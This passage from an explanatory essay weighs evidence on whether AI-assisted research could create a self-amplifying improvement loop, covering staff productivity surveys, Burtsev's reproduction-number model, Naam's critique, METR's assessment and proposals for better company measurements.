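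Staff surveys give far higher numbers. Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months before, they had reported half that gain for an earlier model. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. If a reported 12-fold gain corresponds to roughly a doubling in the pace of progress, the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is probably also much too high.

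### Does each improvement lead to more than one other?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same threshold with a reproduction number, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress, not the elasticity of substitution. If an improvement could make research 6% more productive, but only half of that gain survives and further progress becomes 4% harder, R is 0.75 and the effect dies out.

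If 80% of the gain survived, R would be 1.2 and the effects would grow. A company could therefore cross the threshold by getting better at reviewing and using AI's work, without any change in what AI can do.

Crossing the threshold might be hard to notice. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than ln R divided by the length of a development cycle. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double, however many researchers there are. Burtsev therefore argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

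Measurements at one company could also miss a loop that runs through several. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements at that company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company's progress would accelerate on its own, but R for the two together is 1.1.

Burtsev proposes this number but doesn't estimate it. No direct estimates exist for *a* or for how quickly progress gets harder, so he chose values for his simulations to produce different kinds of behaviour. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 15 shortens the time from human-level AI to superintelligence from 53 years to less than six months. The model helps explain what companies should measure, but its dates aren't evidence about how soon anything will happen.

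### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same quantity as Cunningham and colleagues, his estimate implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate would need to rise only 1.8-fold, but the version in which people's work makes up a third of research effort gives 0.19, which is within Naam's range.

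Naam again relies on the gap between benchmarks and real research. With 80% reliability, OpenAI's models could complete only research tasks that take about 15 minutes, while an extrapolation from benchmarks suggests about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 16 times as long. This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme alone, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop, which can be strong even if people remain involved throughout.

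*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion) summarises Naam's other arguments and the responses to them. Naam expects each gain in ability to speed up research by less than the one before, and sees no sign that progress is accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. But costs would rise whenever ideas get harder to find, which can happen whether r is above or below 1.

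The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could practise on problems whose answers are easy to check. The comparison may hold for making code faster, but it is less convincing for choosing which large experiment to run, because each answer can take months and a lot of computing power.

METR's assessment is the closest thing to an empirical reply to Naam, though METR didn't write it as one. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength, 0.1 to 0.2, implies that the loop would eventually speed up progress by only 11% to 25%, whereas METR's central figures imply 72%. The two are just compatible at the bottom of METR's range, where progress is 30% faster and AI accounts for 24 percentage points of the increase. Naam's estimate therefore looks too low, unless METR has credited AI with gains that had other causes.

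### Which measurements would help most?

The most useful figure would be the rate at which frontier models become more efficient at a fixed level of performance. Changing only this input moves the estimated strength of the loop from 0.56 to 1.18, and it explains more of the variance in Tadepalli's simulation than any other input. Public estimates of training compute have been unreliable since 2024, but companies could report how much compute they need to train and run each new model at the performance of an older one.

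The split of research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour affects both r and the value of extra AI labour. Suppose AI labour averaged 5% of research spending at a company while growing 100-fold in six months, and the other inputs tripled every year. Total research input would then grow by 1.50 log points a year instead of 1.10. If software efficiency still only tripled each year, r would fall from 1 to 0.73, and the gain needed per ECI point would rise from 15% to 21%.

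Chan and colleagues say that the companies' voluntary reporting of such indicators is incomplete and uneven, and suggest that governments consider making it compulsory.

A company could measure the gain per point directly by giving a newer model to randomly chosen researchers and comparing their progress with that of colleagues who keep the old one. Finding out whether experiments limit progress is harder. Ho and Whitfill proposed assigning computing budgets at random, and Cunningham and colleagues would also assign staff at random, perhaps using AI agents in place of people to save money. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but informed by daily experience of the bottlenecks.

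Companies have reasons to keep the best data private. In the published assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.
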